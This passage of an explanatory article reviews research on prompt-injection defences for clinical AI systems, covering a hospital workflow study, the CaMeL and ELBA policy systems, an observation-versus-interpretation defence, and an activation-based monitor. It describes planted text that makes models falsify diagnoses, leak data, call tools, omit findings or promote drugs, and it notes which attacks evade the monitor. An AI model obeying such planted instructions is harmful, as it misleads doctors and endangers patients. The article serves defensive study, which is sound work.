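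Kearns planted 20 attacks in text fields of the record and 20 in notes attached to X-rays that the system retrieves, and ran each on five small commercial models. The redesign reduced successful attacks from 73 to 35 out of 200. The table breaks down these results by the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Successes, original workflow | Successes, redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a text field | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
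| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved note | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Make the model use a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The attacks that used a tool provide some of the clearest evidence for fixed rules. In six of the seven trials where the redesign stopped such an attack, the model still followed the planted instruction and tried to use the tool, but the list of permitted tools blocked it.

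Changing a diagnosis requires no forbidden tool, so the list couldn't prevent it. Two attacks were disguised as a physician's note with an instruction to report a particular probability of Covid-19, and both succeeded against all five models in both workflows. The screening program rejected only two of the 20 attacks in text fields, and both used obvious phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions".

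The application already ran Covid-Net, an image classifier that estimates the probability of Covid-19 from a chest X-ray. But the result passed through the language model that wrote the report, and the model could change it. Kearns proposes having ordinary software insert such values into the report after the model finishes, then checking the model's text against them. This would extend the lookup that catches the invented potassium value to the rest of the report, but Kearns has not tested the proposal.

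The study has several weaknesses. One person designed, ran and scored the attacks, and grouped them by goal only after seeing the results. The original workflow also had few safeguards, so the comparison can't show how much the redesign would improve a reasonably well-built system. Still, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5% with the redesign.

### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, a 2025 design, aims to prevent planted text from choosing actions. One language model writes a program for the task from the user's request alone, before the system reads any documents. A second model reads the documents but cannot use any tools. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the software also checks each tool use against the origin of the data involved.

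For the invented patient, the program might fetch her prescriptions and laboratory results, have the second model list the allergies in each letter, and compile a report. The planted passage could not add a step that emails her record to the attacker or remove the step that compares metformin with her eGFR. A policy could also stop the falsified potassium value by preventing the software from copying values from letters into the laboratory field.

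CaMeL would offer much less protection against a false statement in the letter that a specialist ruled out the allergy. The report has to use the letter's contents, so the statement could still reach the doctor. A policy that kept everything from letters out of the report would also remove the genuine warning.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA. ELBA lets the model write more code after reading documents. A type checker rejects unsafe code before it runs, and further checks restrict what the code can do once it has read untrusted text. The researchers ran both systems on 21 AgentDojo tasks in a simulated workplace chat, using four commercial models from 2026. Each row combines the results for all four models, for a total of 84 attempts.

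| System | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 61 of 84 | 20 of 84 |
| ELBA | 64 of 84 | 37 of 84 |

These runs contained no attacks, so the difference between the columns is the effect of the policies on ordinary work. CaMeL completed about a third as many tasks with the policies as without them. ELBA did better but took about three times as long to run as CaMeL. ELBA's designers ran the comparison themselves, and one set of chat tasks may not predict how the policies would affect work in a hospital.

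All four models resisted all 105 standard attacks in both systems even without policies, so these attacks did not show a benefit from the policies. Newer attacks can be much stronger, so Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case by altering ELBA to make its models carry out any planted instruction they read. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. Under these attacks, the models completed between 40% and 48% of their tasks with policies, and between 67% and 76% without.

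This is good evidence that a fixed policy can contain a model that an attacker fully controls. But the guarantee covers only what the policy forbids, and the researchers did not run this worst-case test on CaMeL.

ELBA can also ensure that a value comes from a trusted source. In another test, the model compiled lists of academic references but could add only complete, unaltered entries from a trusted database. None of the 925 references contained an invented detail, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent. A hospital could use the same technique to ensure that every laboratory value in a report comes from the laboratory's database. This would keep the invented potassium value out of the entire report, including the free-text summary.

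### Checking judgements against observations

Defending against the slanted claim about warfarin requires a different method, because no fixed rule can assess it. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) proposes one for medical multi-agent systems, in which several language models discuss a case before deciding. Discussion alone offers little protection, because all the models read the same record and one planted passage can mislead most of them in the same way.

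The defence relies on a distinction doctors already make in their notes between *observations* (symptoms, examination results and test results) and *interpretations* (diagnoses, recommendations and instructions). After the system makes its decision, the defence takes four steps.

1. A small language model labels each sentence of the record as an observation or an interpretation.
2. A larger model determines whether any interpretation supports the decision or rules out an alternative. If none does, the decision stands.
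3. Otherwise, the larger model judges every interpretation against the observations and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the decision.
4. The software removes the interpretations that fail, and the system decides again.

In one example, a newborn has been exposed to HIV and needs preventive treatment. A planted note claims that experts recommend only reassurance, and the system adopts this advice. The defence removes the note because the observations don't support it, and the system then recommends the treatment.

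Sakib and colleagues tested the defence on 591 medical exam questions with eight kinds of planted text. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer to the wrong answer the attacker chose. In the table, MDAgents and MedAgents are multi-agent systems, and PromptArmor is an earlier defence that looks for injected text and removes it.

| System and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PromptArmor | Attack success, new defence | Accuracy without an attack, before and after adding the new defence |
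|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen model | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 90.9%, 90.5% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 89.3%, 89.0% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.4%, 90.0% |
| Single Llama model | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 83.2%, 82.9% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% | 81.4%, 81.2% |

Much of the large improvement over PromptArmor seems to come from separating the two kinds of sentence. When the researchers removed the first step, the planted text could serve as evidence for itself, and the fake expert consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 10% for the full defence.

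The defence also helped on Lee and colleagues' MPIB benchmark, where the attack is in a retrieved document. The share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%, a smaller reduction than on the exam questions.

Language models make every judgement in this defence, so it isn't a deterministic checker. When the system had followed the planted text, the first model correctly labelled the text as an interpretation in 97% of cases. The second step passed on 96% of those, and the third step rejected the text in 87% of the cases that reached it. Multiplying the three rates suggests that the defence caught about 81% of the cases where the system had followed the planted text, with most failures in the third step.

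Attacks succeed considerably more often when the attacker can revise the planted text. When the researchers rewrote it up to five times after seeing the system's answers, 27% to 35% of attacks succeeded with the defence and 54% to 84% without it.

The small loss of ordinary accuracy may also understate the harm the defence would do in practice. On records without planted text, the defence intervened only about 1% of the time, probably because exam questions contain few outside opinions. To test its effect on good advice, the researchers added true notes that pointed to the right answer. On a set of very hard questions, these notes raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 37% to 83%, but the defence removed many of them and reduced accuracy to 52%. The model tends to reject advice that it can't confirm from its own knowledge. A specialist's letter is most useful when it contains such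 advice, so a hospital using the defence could lose much of the letter's value.

Of the six results, this defence addresses the slanted claim about warfarin most directly. It might also stop the naproxen recommendation if a planted opinion caused it. It does not protect against the invented potassium value, because it assumes all observations are true. The planted sentence about the allergy could also pass, since a specialist's test result looks like an observation. Sakib and colleagues say altered findings have to be checked at their source, which a deterministic checker can do for coded values. The two methods could complement each other, though nobody appears to have tested them together.

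### Looking for injections inside the model

None of these defences reliably catches a planted instruction to leave out the allergy warning. Hauke and colleagues' monitoring method is the most promising so far. It examines the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text.

A second model, the verbalizer, turns the activations for each word or part of a word in the answer into a short English description. Its developers trained it together with another model that had to rebuild the activations from the description alone, which rewards descriptions that preserve information. A judge model then reads all the descriptions and decides whether the model that wrote the answer was following a hidden instruction. The judge never sees the patient's letter, so the planted text cannot instruct it directly.

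In the case where the planted guidance caused the summary to omit a kidney cancer, the descriptions included the phrase "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout". The judge flagged nothing in the summary itself as suspicious.

The next table gives the detection rates for attacks on Gemma-3-27B.

| Planted text | Detected when the goal was to omit diagnoses | Detected when the goal was to promote a drug |
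|---|---|---|
| Fake guidance in a letter | 49 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Forged marker in a letter | 45 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Fake guidance in an image | 18 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Forged marker in an image | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The results for omissions are impressive, and they also held for Llama-3.3-70B, where the monitor detected 49 of 50 attacks with fake guidance and all 50 with a forged marker. But the planted text in these tests made the model omit every diagnosis and write in a distinctive reassuring style. An instruction to omit one allergy might leave a much weaker trace.

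The monitor was worst at detecting the most effective attack. The forged marker in a letter made Gemma recommend the attacker's drug in all 50 cases, and the monitor flagged only 7 of them. For Llama, it flagged 6 of 50 answers under this attack and the same number when the letter contained no planted text. Hauke and colleagues haven't tested attacks designed to evade the monitor, or false statements that contain no instruction, so the method can't be relied on to catch the planted sentence on the allergy test.

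The method takes a lot of computation because the verbalizer has to write a description for every piece of the answer. It also needs access to the activations, which a hospital using a commercial model would not normally have.

False alarms could also be a problem. The monitor flagged two of 100 Gemma answers based on unaltered letters. At that rate, if one letter in 1,000 contained a planted instruction to omit diagnoses, only about one warning in 21 would be correct.
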